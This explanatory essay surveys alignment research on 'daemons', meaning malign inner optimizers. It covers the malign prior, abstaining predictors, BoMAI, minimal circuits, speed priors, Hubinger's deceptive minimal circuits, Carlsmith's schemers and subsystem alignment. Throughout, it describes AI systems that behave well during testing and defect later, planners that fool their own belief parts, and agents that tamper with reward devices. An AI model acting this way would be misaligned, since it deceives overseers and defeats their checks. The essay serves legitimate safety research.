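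If updating one cell takes 30 weights, a network that shares them across a grid of 100 by 100 cells needs 30,000 weights to run the game for 1,000 steps. A network that doesn't share needs 300 million, and training has to set every one of them correctly. Christiano thought networks like that were probably benign. They amount to a very severe speed prior, in which every step of computation costs some description length. Taylor suggested looking for a version of the argument that covers networks with some sharing. It would need one to say much about today's language models, which apply the same weights to every word of a text. (Whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain a daemon is a closely related question.)

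### Declining to answer

Kosoy's comments on Taylor's post split the problem into two tiers. The first is to give the true hypothesis a probability in the same range as the malicious ones, and the second is to behave sensibly while both kinds remain plausible.

Kosoy suggested raising the weight of the true hypothesis by letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code with almost no complexity penalty. The honest program could then locate our camera with a short description, "find the place in space and time where this code is running". Locating the camera had been the longest part of that program. The designers could also supply the laws of physics and reduce the penalty for using them.

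The predictor can behave sensibly only if it notices where its hypotheses disagree. A long period of observation wouldn't expose the malicious hypotheses, because they would diverge from the truth only late. Kosoy proposed that an agent learning a teacher's goals should heavily discount the times about which its hypotheses disagree. The agent might then learn only the teacher's near-term goals, such as staying alive and keeping control of resources, but acting on those should still lead to decent behaviour.

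Another commenter likened this to "knows what it knows" learning, a framework from Li, Littman and Walsh in which a learner must either be accurate or admit that it doesn't know. Take a predictor that forecasts a manager's yes-or-no answers and has three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | The manager's true answers |
| B | 4% | The same, except "no" to everything on Fridays |
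| C | 95% | The same, except "yes" to handing over the company's accounts |

The predictor answers only when all three agree. On the first Friday, B predicts "no" and the others predict "yes", so the predictor abstains. Somebody asks the manager, who says yes, and B is eliminated. Months later a caller wants the company's accounts. C predicts "yes", A predicts "no", and the predictor abstains again. The manager says no, which eliminates C. A predictor that followed the weights would have predicted "yes" with 99 per cent confidence and handed over the accounts.

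If one of N hypotheses is right and none of them involves chance, this method abstains at most N − 1 times and never makes a mistake, however little weight the right one has. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, and a predictor that consulted all of them would hardly ever answer, so it has to ignore the unlikely ones. If it ignores every hypothesis with a weight below one in a thousand, and the true one has a weight of one in 8,192, as in the earlier illustration of the malign prior, it discards the true one, and no remaining hypothesis contradicts C. The method therefore helps only if the true hypothesis starts with enough weight to be consulted.

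Even when this approach works, the predictor abstains on the accounts, because a deceptive agent has a reason to lie about them. In Taylor's test case, people must then wait the full year to learn the true answer, which is the wait they wanted the predictor to help them avoid.

### Why Taylor stopped

Building predictors that abstain is close to inductive ambiguity identification, one of the eight problems in the MIRI agenda that Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). The problem is to get a system to detect when its training data leave the answer open. Taylor officially led the agenda, but wrote in June 2017 in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that progress had been slow and the work on ambiguity now looked like a dead end, though Taylor wasn't very confident of that.

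The main reason was that the problems were difficult. Taylor had chosen them because they seemed important and might be solvable, without a strong sense of how a solution would go. MIRI's more abstract work on logic had gone better, and Taylor thought this was partly because researchers could recognize a good answer when they saw one.

Taylor thought benign induction was hard philosophically as well as mathematically. After thinking about it for a long time, Taylor couldn't imagine what the premises or the conclusion of a satisfying proof would be, and concluded that formalizing the current ideas would fail because the ideas themselves were confused. A few people have since produced proofs, though they had to make assumptions to do so.

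### Asking an advisor

Kosoy dealt with disagreement among hypotheses by letting a person decide. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that knows neither its environment nor its reward can at any time let an "advisor" who knows both choose the action. Kosoy proved a performance guarantee for this arrangement. The agent acts alone only when it is confident enough that the advisor might have done the same thing, and the further ahead it plans, the more confident it has to be. It generalizes from what it has seen, so it doesn't need to have met the identical situation before.

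In 2018 Kosoy made this part of a wider research programme that covered daemons. Suppose a distant superintelligence, which Kosoy called Mu, simulates the AI's environment and makes the simulation diverge from Earth at some crucial moment. An AI that expects the divergence will be unsure what to do at that moment, so it hands the decision to the advisor. The advisor behaves as a person on Earth would, so the AI can discard the hypothesis that it is in Mu's simulation.

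Kosoy acknowledged that this might fail if the Mu hypothesis were overwhelmingly more likely than Earth, since the AI would then have no reason to ask. The example of the manager has the same weakness, and Kosoy again hoped to fix it by counting the AI's own source code as a single unit of length. The scheme also needs an advisor who is ready to take over at any time and doesn't make irreversible mistakes, and it assumes that an action has the same effects whoever takes it.

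Mu attacks through the AI's ordinary outputs. Kosoy called such attackers Cartesian daemons, after Descartes' separation of mind and world. A non-Cartesian daemon would break out of the software or use the physical side effects of the computation. The oscillator that Bird and Layzell evolved did something somewhat similar when it picked up radio signals from nearby computers. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a guide by the researcher Steven Byrnes, treats non-Cartesian daemons as a loophole that needs to be closed.

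Kosoy suggested running the whole AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with scrambled data without unscrambling them. A daemon inside would have nothing intelligible to work with, as long as the encryption held and physics allowed no exotic way around it. But this would slow the AI down enormously, perhaps so much that it lost out to unsafe competitors. The alternative was to formally verify the software, the hardware and its surroundings with extreme care, then show that the daemons would lose, using an analysis that didn't yet exist.

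### An AI with no use for the outside world

Before Michael Cohen argued in 2021 that agents inside a program couldn't learn to control its output, he had co-written a proof about an agent confined to a room. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent called BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". It runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. It is designed to maximize only the rewards in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero. Events outside the room therefore happen too late to increase its rewards, so it has no reason to seek power there.

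This reasoning holds only if BoMAI believes it. In one world-model that fits its experience, reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. The two agree as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, but an agent that plans with the memory-cell model might trick the operator into arranging, after leaving the room, for the cell to be tampered with. As before, both hypotheses fit the past data equally well, so the prior has to separate them.

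Cohen and colleagues penalize memory instead of time. A model's weight includes a factor of β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, needing 100 extra cells divides a model's starting weight by 2¹⁰⁰. Memory used between episodes is not penalized, so a model can save memory during an episode by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and bringing it up to date afterwards.

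They call a world-model benign if the rewards in it don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode brought about. The proof then goes as follows:

1. With enough experience, the model that BoMAI plans with becomes, and stays, as accurate as you like.
2. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one.
3. If β is small enough, BoMAI will very probably stop using models that need more memory than the true one.
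4. So from some episode onward, it very probably plans only with benign models.

They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults less and less often.

The safety result depends entirely on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is modest. Among the better-scoring programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof also covers only the long run. The arguments about the period before BoMAI settles down are informal, and they remain so in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

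In the malign prior, a simulated civilization could therefore do its scheming between episodes, when memory is free, and carry over only a short note, so the memory penalty would barely affect it. The guarantee of eventual accuracy would get rid of it, but that guarantee allows a false prediction early on, just as Solomonoff's error bound does.

### A cautious imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) comes closer to the example of the manager. Its program imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and starts with a weighted list of models of what that person would do. It ranks the models by weight and considers only those whose weight is at least a small number α times the combined weight of the model itself and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These probabilities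 usually add up to less than 1, and the program asks the demonstrator what to do with the remaining probability.

Suppose the imitator has only models A and C left, and somebody asks for the accounts. A gives "yes" a probability of 5 per cent and "no" 95 per cent, while C gives the reverse. The lowest probability for each answer is 5 per cent, so the imitator gives each answer 5 per cent of the time and asks the manager the other 90 per cent of the time. As long as the true model is on its list, the imitator is never more likely to take an action itself than the real person would be.

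Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model, with initial weight w, stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that the imitator asks the person for help less and less often, and that anything extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The environment can change in any way and never has to reset, whereas earlier proofs about imitation required resets.

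The bounds are weak, though. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, the true model survives with at least 99 per cent probability, but with two possible actions the proven limit on questions is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. Strictly, this limit applies to the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking. It grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so a true model with a starting weight of 2^(−1000) would have a limit of about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰.

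The imitator can do far better in practice. In one test, it imitated an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations start to look wrong. The imitator began with about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with a client wanting a restaurant in roughly three steps out of eight, it requested help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. But none of the models contained anyone trying to deceive the imitator, so the test provides little evidence about malign hypotheses.

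### When none of the hypotheses is true

Both proofs assume that the truth is on the list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. In the manager example, if hypothesis A were missing and B and C agreed on a wrong answer, the predictor would give that answer without hesitating.

Kosoy thinks this is a basic difficulty for any realistic agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an update of the 2018 programme, argues that an agent can only use hypotheses it has enough computing power to evaluate. The real world contains the agent itself and much else, so no such hypothesis can describe it fully. Kosoy has worked on hypotheses that describe only part of the world, with the agent preparing for the worst that each one allows. In the same update, Kosoy is unenthusiastic about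 speed priors and their relatives, since they usually lead to agents that could run in principle but not in any reasonable time.

Others have gone back to repairing the prior. Christiano came to think the mistake was building a system with the wrong prior. A hypothesis containing agents predicts better than its rivals because the agents use a better prior, which includes the anthropic update. If the predictor's own prior were as good as theirs, such a hypothesis would need extra bits without predicting any better. He found this plausible enough to make it his preferred plan, but said it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice.

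Kosoy's diagnosis is similar. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple. A Solomonoff predictor instead looks for the simplest account of its own inputs, which is like preferring the theory with the shortest description of the colours at each point on one person's retina. Kosoy calls this Cartesian privilege, and it led the summoned being in the wizard story to think that the world revolved around it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes an alternative, Physicalist Superimitation, which uses hypotheses about the physical world and should learn the user's values and act on them. Kosoy describes it as a hypothesized protocol, with most of the work still to come.

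That work has continued. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* lists posts seeking people to mentor on the agenda in February 2025 and inviting applications again in January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has also made learning theory a research area, and its *Learning Theory* includes a hidden optimiser among the reasons a model might do well in training and then act unsafely elsewhere.

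## Would an ideal or maximally efficient agent still contain daemons?

The predictors that Taylor and others tried to repair had faults, such as a prior that gives too much weight to simulated aliens. In February 2017 Taylor asked whether an agent without such faults could still contain something that works against it. On 11 February Taylor answered that this shouldn't happen to an ideal agent. By 23 February Taylor had decided that an agent with limited computing power would probably contain daemons even if it wasted none of that power, and would have to use some of it to suppress them.

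### What the alien engineer knows

Taylor turned the story of the Neptune rocket into a small formal model in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* A rocket design is a string of bits, x. S(x) is 1 if the rocket reaches Neptune and 0 otherwise, and T(x) is 1 if the rocket is treacherous, meaning it also works for the alien. The agent cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery, so suppose it scores each design as 10·S(x) − T(x), while the alien wants the rocket to be treacherous.

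Good designs have to be hard to find, so Taylor uses a hash function, which turns any string into a fixed-length output that looks random. The only practical way to get a particular kind of output is to keep trying strings.

- A design works if its hash starts with 100 zeros.
- A design is treacherous if its own first bit is 1.
- The agent knows of no working design.
- The alien knows two, one that starts with 0 and one that starts with 1.

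The agent would need about 2¹⁰⁰ tries to find a working design by itself, which would take some 40 billion years at a trillion tries a second. The alien sends the treacherous design. The agent hashes it once and sees the 100 zeros. The first bit is 1, so the agent also knows the design is treacherous. It builds the rocket anyway, because a treacherous rocket is worth 9 points and no rocket is worth 0.

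Taylor assumes that both agents use causal decision theory, so each picks the act with the best effects while treating the other's behavior as fixed. An agent that could commit in advance to rejecting treacherous designs might do better, provided that the alien prefers a safe rocket to no rocket.

If the agent can see both designs, it chooses the safe one, scores 10 and ignores the alien's message. The alien is as clever and hostile as before, but it no longer has any influence. In this model, the danger comes entirely from the alien knowing something the agent doesn't.

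The alien knows a logical fact, one that follows from calculation alone, like the millionth digit of pi. It is strange that the agent doesn't know this fact too, because the alien is a simulation running on the agent's own computer. In principle, the agent could read off whatever the alien works out. Taylor thought an ideal agent would do so, and would then have no reason to take the alien's advice.

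Known algorithms fall short of this. MIRI's logical inductor, published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which small programs, called traders, bet on them. The price of a bet is the probability. Suppose a trader has computed that some large number is prime while the market still prices that claim at 10 cents on the dollar. The trader buys, and the price rises. Taylor pointed out that traders have some information before the inductor does, and that the inductor gets it only through their trades. A trader that had made enough money on accurate bets could presumably afford to place a misleading one.

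Taylor thought that someone might design an algorithm that incorporates, at the top level, every logical fact computed anywhere inside it. This would not work if, for example, the fastest way to reason about rockets were to simulate an agent with other values, and nobody could extract the facts about rockets from that agent. Taylor noted that the orthogonality thesis would then fail, since the most efficient way to get some abilities would be to run an agent with different goals.

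One commenter thought that ordinary approximations already put an agent in this position. Suppose the exact method for a problem of size n takes about 2ⁿ steps, while an opaque shortcut takes n² steps but has a small bias in an unknown direction. For n = 50, that is about a quadrillion steps against 2,500. The agent doesn't have the compute to check the shortcut's answers, so it may be sensible to presume that the shortcut is adversarial, even though it contains useful information. The commenter guessed that an inductor could probably absorb this information, but that doing so would conflict with running fast.

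### The immune system

In a later post, Taylor accepts that conflict and pictures an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and subagents with subgoals at each level below. Each time a goal passes down a level, something may corrupt it, such as an error from a rough approximation, and the corrupted subagent is then a daemon. A maximally efficient agent would therefore have some daemons and would spend part of its resources on what Taylor calls an immune system.

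An agent that protects itself against daemons has fewer resources left for its goals than an unprotected rival would, but Taylor argues that no rival can stay unprotected for long. If daemons take over an agent, they have to run it, and then they face daemons of their own. Either they protect themselves effectively or something else takes over from them. Unless it is "daemons all the way down", the chain ends with an agent whose protection works.

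Taylor compares this with cancer in whales. A cancer can take over one whale, but it can't gather food, and it would need defences against cancers of its own. Any creature that lived as whales do would need the same defences, so cancer doesn't put whales at a disadvantage against creatures that could replace them.

The whale comparison is about populations, so it is less reassuring for an individual whale that has cancer. A daemon that wants one irreversible outcome, such as launching a rocket full of its own robots, doesn't need to run the agent afterwards, so it can skip the defences that a permanent replacement would need. The argument does support the narrower claim that an agent with the original goals can protect itself as well as any daemon that hopes to replace it permanently.

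Taylor also described a case where the immune system would miss some attacks. Some agents might have goals about an idealized computer rather than the physical machine they run on. Real memory chips are vulnerable to row hammer, in which a program that reads the same rows over and over can flip bits in the rows next to them. This can't happen on the ideal computer, so an agent that cared only about that computer would defend itself against approximation errors but not against row hammer, and its daemons could deliberately exploit the gap. Kosoy had the same worry about non-Cartesian daemons, which break out through the physical side of a computation. Taylor suggested giving an agent with idealized goals a strong aversion to having any large effect, in the hope that this would also limit its effect on our world.

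### When security costs multiply

The alternative is to add more protection than efficiency requires and accept a slower agent. Taylor doubted that the loss of efficiency would stay modest. Suppose the world used 10 per cent more resources to keep nations from taking it over, each nation used 10 per cent more to guard against its cities, each city 10 per cent more to guard against individuals, and so on down to the parts of cells. If these increases multiply, ten nested levels multiply total resource use by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and twenty levels by about 6.7.

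A fixed overhead, even a large one, might be bearable, but here the overhead keeps rising as systems get bigger and have more levels, so the safest large agents would fall further and further behind. Taylor wasn't sure that this "fractal" picture was realistic, but thought it would obstruct any formal analysis as long as it was plausible.

In a comment on the post, Christiano wrote that he found "daemons all the way down" relatively plausible, because agents might accept takeovers by their own daemons. Suppose each agent loses a fifth of what it values to its daemons. If its values are common among daemons, agents like it are also taking a fifth from others, so it breaks even without using resources on defence. An agent could cheat by trying to take over its parent while defending itself against its own parts, but defence takes resources, and Christiano thought that strong enough internal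 competition would eliminate such cheats.

Human values would do badly in that economy. An agent built to serve people would lose its fifth every time, with no daemons elsewhere to win it back. It could defend itself, but if the overhead of doing so grew with the agent's complexity, it would lose ground to agents without defences. In Christiano's version the overhead grows with the logarithm of the agent's complexity, which is slower than multiplying at every level but still without limit. The most efficient agents would pursue a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have.

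Goals and ability would then no longer vary independently, and Christiano thought this the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail. In an Arbital poll some years earlier, he had given the thesis by far the lowest probability. The only solution he could see was for people to coordinate and build an efficient but daemon-prone agent only after confirming that the daemons' values would give them enough in return, a deal he called radically confusing. He didn't expect the overhead to cause an unrecoverable problem in practice, but it would rule out any proof that a safe agent can be as efficient as an unsafe one at every scale.

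*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, reaches a related conclusion from competition between agents. It argues that agents whose goals lead directly to more intelligence and more options will tend to outlast the others, so if agents' goals converge on anything, it will be improving intelligence. Christiano's version needs the extra assumption that policing one's own parts takes more effort as the agent grows, which nobody has measured.

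### The smallest circuit

Christiano looked for a case where efficiency should rule out daemons. In *Open question*, he asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit consists of gates that each perform a simple operation, such as AND, on one or two bits. Its wires only run forwards, so it can't loop, and repeating a step a million times takes a million copies of the gates. A short program that simulates a whole universe therefore becomes a gigantic circuit. Christiano thought that daemons threaten Solomonoff induction because it allows "too much compute", and choosing the smallest circuit limits compute.

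Suppose a daemon with 1,005,000 gates forecasts the weather. A million gates compute the forecast, and the other 5,000 compute whether now is a good time to forecast honestly. Throughout the test period, their output is "yes". Replacing those 5,000 gates with a wire that always carries "yes" gives a smaller circuit that makes the same forecasts during the test. The daemon was therefore not the smallest circuit for the task, and the smaller one cannot switch to dishonest forecasts later.

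This also avoids Taylor's puzzle about how to extract knowledge from an agent. The daemon has to do the useful computation somewhere, and choosing the smallest circuit amounts to considering every possible way of extracting that computation, including ways no engineer would think of.

Proving this intuition is harder. The forecast and the scheming may not sit in separate parts of the circuit, since one gate can serve both. In the extreme case, the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, meaning it has been rewritten so that it behaves exactly as before but nobody can efficiently work out how. No efficient procedure could then turn it into a smaller circuit that does the job. Christiano concluded that most of the obvious proof strategies were ruled out.

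A commenter pointed out that the procedure doesn't need to be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. That's right, and it removes one obstacle, but it doesn't prove the claim. Christiano's first difficulty was a different one, that nobody has defined exactly what a daemon is. He expected the attempt at a proof to produce better definitions.

Readers also proposed ways a minimal circuit might contain an unwanted optimizer. In one example, the circuit has to predict a powerful agent whose behaviour includes random noise. Memorizing the noise takes extra gates, so the smallest adequate circuit leaves it out and pursues the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does.

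In another example, a circuit predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. Anything that predicts an opponent well may contain one, so that alone should not count against the circuit. But suppose the opponent knows that the later games will differ from the practice games. During practice it imitates a different player, whose strategies look beatable and whose real strength shows only later. The smallest circuit that fits the practice games then contains that player, and whoever relies on the circuit wins in practice and loses afterwards. In both examples, the optimizer was already part of what the circuit had to predict.

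### Goals before and after the target

Wei Dai raised a different kind of case. Suppose people look for the smallest circuit that does as well as a human at leaving descendants, within some range of environments. Aiming directly at food and friends, which lead to descendants in those environments, takes less computation than reasoning out every action from the goal of having as many descendants as possible. The smallest circuit would therefore pursue food and friends, even in a world where they no longer led to descendants.

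Christiano agreed that this was important, and the exchange produced a distinction between upstream and downstream daemons. An upstream daemon wants something that usually leads to the target the search selects for, as a taste for sugar once led to descendants. A downstream daemon wants something it can get by hitting that target. It performs well in order to survive the selection and act later, like the saleswoman who plans to open a rival shop.

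Christiano acknowledged that cutting out 5,000 gates works only on downstream daemons. A circuit whose goal is simply food has no step for deciding whether to behave well, so there is nothing to remove, and its narrow goal may be what makes it small.

Christiano had always thought upstream daemons much more likely but much easier to deal with. For example, if an AI seeks red things when it should seek doors, people can test it in more kinds of maze and retrain it. A downstream daemon would understand what the tests were for. In the comments, he explained that in the more pessimistic view of MIRI and others, a daemon starts upstream and becomes downstream as it improves. Without the second step, he thought, it was hard to be so pessimistic about testing an AI in a wider range of cases.

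### Why search when you could store the answer?

Demski tried a similar argument on the speed prior in July 2018. The argument looks harder to defend there than for the minimal circuit, since the speed prior penalizes doubling a program's running time only as much as adding one bit to its length. A thousandfold slowdown adds a penalty of only about 10 bits.

Demski called the argument in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* "very fake" but hoped it would lead to real mathematics. The argument assumes that intelligence can come only from brute-force search or from built-in advice, each bit of which halves the remaining search.

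Suppose the answer to a problem is 1,000 bits long. A program that contains the answer has a length penalty of about 1,000 bits. A program that tries every possibility can be very short, but it may run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which adds a time penalty of 1,000 bits. A program with 400 bits of advice has a penalty of 400 bits for length and 600 for time. The total penalty is the same in each case, so a daemon that finds the answer by intelligent search can't have more weight than a program that contains it. Demski admitted that "at most equally likely" might be a rather sad conclusion.

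The assumption fails on an example from the comments, a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1. Trying every combination takes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes roughly a billion steps, which counts as 30 bits. If the program for it is 500 bits long, the total is 530 bits, compared with 1,000 for writing down the solution. The commenter thought the assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that scales as well as elimination does. But if all intelligence were like that, no agent could be both intelligent and short, and brute force would be the best way to build one.

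Demski had suggested that humans search cleverly because evolution stored advice in their genes. Another commenter objected that a genome holds only about 4 billion bits, mostly about low-level biology, while people have written far more bits of text that random typing would never have produced. Someone replied that a little advice can produce wildly improbable behavior. For example, a few bits of instruction could make a species print 20 gigabytes of the letter "a". They suggested that a short learning program might account for human writing in the same way.

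The post still shifts the worry from pure search to shortcuts like elimination. On Demski's accounting, a daemon gains nothing over a stored answer if intelligence is nothing but search. But if some shortcuts amount to intelligence of a kind that people don't recognize, a daemon could be smarter than the search that found it.

### A circuit that learns

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, from September 2019, gives a conditional "yes". Hubinger wrote it at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor. The idea is to choose tasks so varied that the smallest circuit has to learn. One such task is "classify this picture using the labelled examples supplied with it". As with the maze maps, storing the solutions is cheaper while the tasks are few, and a general method is cheaper once there are enough of them. The argument then runs as follows:

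1. Assume a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with a good enough average score learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the learning finds a deceptive policy.
3. Build a single task that starts by picking one task from the set at random and then continues exactly as that task would.
4. The score on this combined task is the average score on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest one for both.
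5. The circuit behaves deceptively on part of the combined task, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

A circuit with no gates to spare could still run a wasteful, scheming policy, because the quickest search for a policy may find a slow one. The circuit must already include enough gates to run any policy it might pick, so picking a leaner one saves no gates. If the circuit favours simple policies, Christiano's worry about simplicity priors also applies to its choices.

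Hubinger observes that the circuit does search for a policy that solves the problem, but some inputs lead it to a bad one. The people who selected the circuit for speed failed to make it select policies for speed too. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and compares it to the tiling agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied, where each agent has to approve of the next.

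A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the claim that the circuit searches. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then a single task exists whose smallest circuit has that property. The reverse is trivial, since a set can contain one task. The proof therefore shows that two open questions have the same answer, but not what the answer is, so the post's conclusion depends on its assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than the post suggested, and said he had included the story about learning to make the assumptions plausible.

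Another commenter disputed that story. People use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognizes images directly, but such a program would be faster if they had it. Selecting for speed should remove the learning for the same reason that it removes the scheming, and leave only the policies that the learning would have found. The program could check which task it faced and then run the ready-made policy for it.

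Hubinger replied that a circuit's size counts everything it stores, so a huge table would lose. He found it hard to see what would beat a method like gradient descent given enough tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. The commenter accepted that a table would fail there but still expected a collection of good rules of thumb to win.

Hubinger seems to have the stronger argument when the answer depends on data that arrive only when the circuit runs. With 1,000 bits of examples there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to store a policy for each. But this shows only that the circuit must process the examples. Gaussian elimination processes its equations and computes the solution directly, without choosing among candidate programs, some of which might be agents. Step 2 requires the circuit to learn in a way that can produce an agent, and nobody has exhibited a task whose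 smallest circuit provably learns that way.

### Charging for the time that scheming takes

Nobody has settled Christiano's question since, and without an agreed definition of a daemon it's hard to say what would settle it. A reviewer of Christiano's post thought Hubinger's argument was a promising framework for showing that minimal circuits can be deceptive. In 2021 Christiano called the argument reasonably convincing, and in the same comment he suggested a sharper question, whether the search for small circuits can itself cause deception or the cause is always something else. If the cause is always something else, people might still use a penalty on computation, as long as they also got any learning inside the model to apply the same penalty.

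Most later work has used the same idea more modestly. *Deception I ain't got time for that* (July 2022) argues that training which favours programs that compute less may select against deceptive models, because they have to keep checking whether they are still in training, while a model that simply does its job doesn't.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (March 2022) discusses a related hope from a report by Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra about getting an AI to tell people what it knows. An AI trained to answer questions might look up the answer in its own model of the world, or it might work out what a human would believe and say that. Imitating the human seems to take much more work, because the AI has to run through everything the human might infer. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a training set that would favor honesty for this reason, and said that this offered more hope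 than their earlier ideas.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cautions that many arguments in the literature rest on high-level reasoning without substantial proofs, and that it isn't clear how well statements about speed priors apply to neural networks. Christiano expressed a similar reservation in 2018, saying that his question had little importance of its own because almost all realistic learning also favours simplicity.

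Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) weighs simplicity against speed. A bias toward simplicity may favor schemers, because almost any simple goal can motivate scheming, while a bias toward speed disfavors them, because scheming takes extra thought. In some of Carlsmith's toy calculations, the simplicity benefit is worth only about 100 parameters. If the speed disadvantage is much larger than that, a moderate bias toward speed would be enough to select against schemers. Developers can push in this direction without a theorem about circuits by putting models under time pressure, limiting their computing power, making them plan in notes that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to detect. Carlsmith concedes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models, which would also reduce scheming.

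## What is the subsystem alignment problem?

Subsystem alignment is the problem of building an agent whose parts don't work against the whole agent or the people who built it. MIRI had used the name since 2017. Demski and Garrabrant gave the fullest account in *Embedded Agency*, released as a series of posts in late 2018. They published a paper version in February 2019 and revised every version in August 2020, so the current text contains later terms such as "mesa-optimizer".

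Emmy, the counterpart of the video game player Alexei, acts in the real world. She is part of the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as the rest of it. She can only think by splitting a question into smaller computations, and the smallest of these aren't intelligent. Having parts lets Emmy improve herself by replacing one, but it also means that one of them could work against her.

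Suppose Emmy wants to save the world and needs money to do it, so she creates a subagent that wants only to make money. The subagent may give her business plans that look ordinary but would destroy the world for a larger profit.

Trusting a successor is a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. A successor takes over the whole job, so it should have all of its maker's goals, but it is hard to trust because it may be much cleverer than its maker. A part does only a piece of the job. If Emmy gave it all her goals, it would have to think about everything she thinks about and save her no work. Emmy also chooses her successor, whereas a part with its own goal may arise by accident. The two problems overlap because an agent that keeps learning for years becomes its own successor.

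### Parts that mislead each other

Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately simple agent with two parts. One forms beliefs and tries to make them accurate, and the other makes plans and uses those beliefs to judge how the plans are going. If the planner becomes much smarter than the other part, it may find it easier to fool that part than to succeed. A factory manager whose bonus depends on a junior bookkeeper's reports faces a similar temptation.

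In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the design's main fault was that the belief part can't see what the planner does. Another reader asked how a belief part could be too strong. Garrabrant replied that it might trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, then make the world easier to predict by destroying everything surprising. He thought this unrealistic and expected a real system to fail in a less tidy way.

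In a fix from Daniel Dewey's 2011 work, the planner scores each plan by running its predicted outcome through the scoring device as it is now. A planner that instead aims for a high reading from the device has a reason to break it so that it always reads 100. With Dewey's fix, the plan to break the device scores poorly, because the working device doesn't give broken devices a high score. Demski and Garrabrant found it striking that this removes a problem that survives many other fixes. But somebody still has to build a device that scores the right thing. If it measures people's satisfaction, the planner might drug them into wanting something easier to provide.

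The same difficulty arises whenever an agent divides a task. An agent that builds houses shouldn't start a subagent that cares only about stairs. It needs one that cares about stairs as part of a house but isn't a second house-builder. Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to tell a part to do X, rather than "convince the wider system that I'm doing X", without giving it the whole system of goals.

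### Four ways for a measure to fail

If Emmy judges a part by some measure of its work, she has to worry about Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. A measure tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to measure once someone optimizes it hard. Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind this in December 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, defined them more carefully. The shop owner who hires by sales could run into all of them:

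- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses good luck. The week's best seller was probably lucky as well as skilled.
- Extremal: hard selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship breaks down. Sellers who chat longer may sell more, but the one who chats longest serves three customers a day.
- Causal: the owner's own action breaks the relationship. Good sellers often stay late, but making everyone stay late won't make them good.
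- Adversarial: someone with a different goal breaks the relationship. An applicant asks friends to come in and buy things.

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about the regressional kind. The regressional kind is much milder.

Suppose an applicant's sales, measured from the average, are skill plus luck. Skill and luck are independent, average zero and vary equally. If someone scores 10, their expected skill is 5, because the total gives no reason to credit either source with more than half. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general formula for values that follow a bell curve. With both averages at zero, it is

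expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If luck's variance is three times that of skill, a score of 10 predicts a skill of only 2.5. The owner should still hire the top scorer, because a higher score always predicts more skill. The owner just shouldn't expect sales like that every week.

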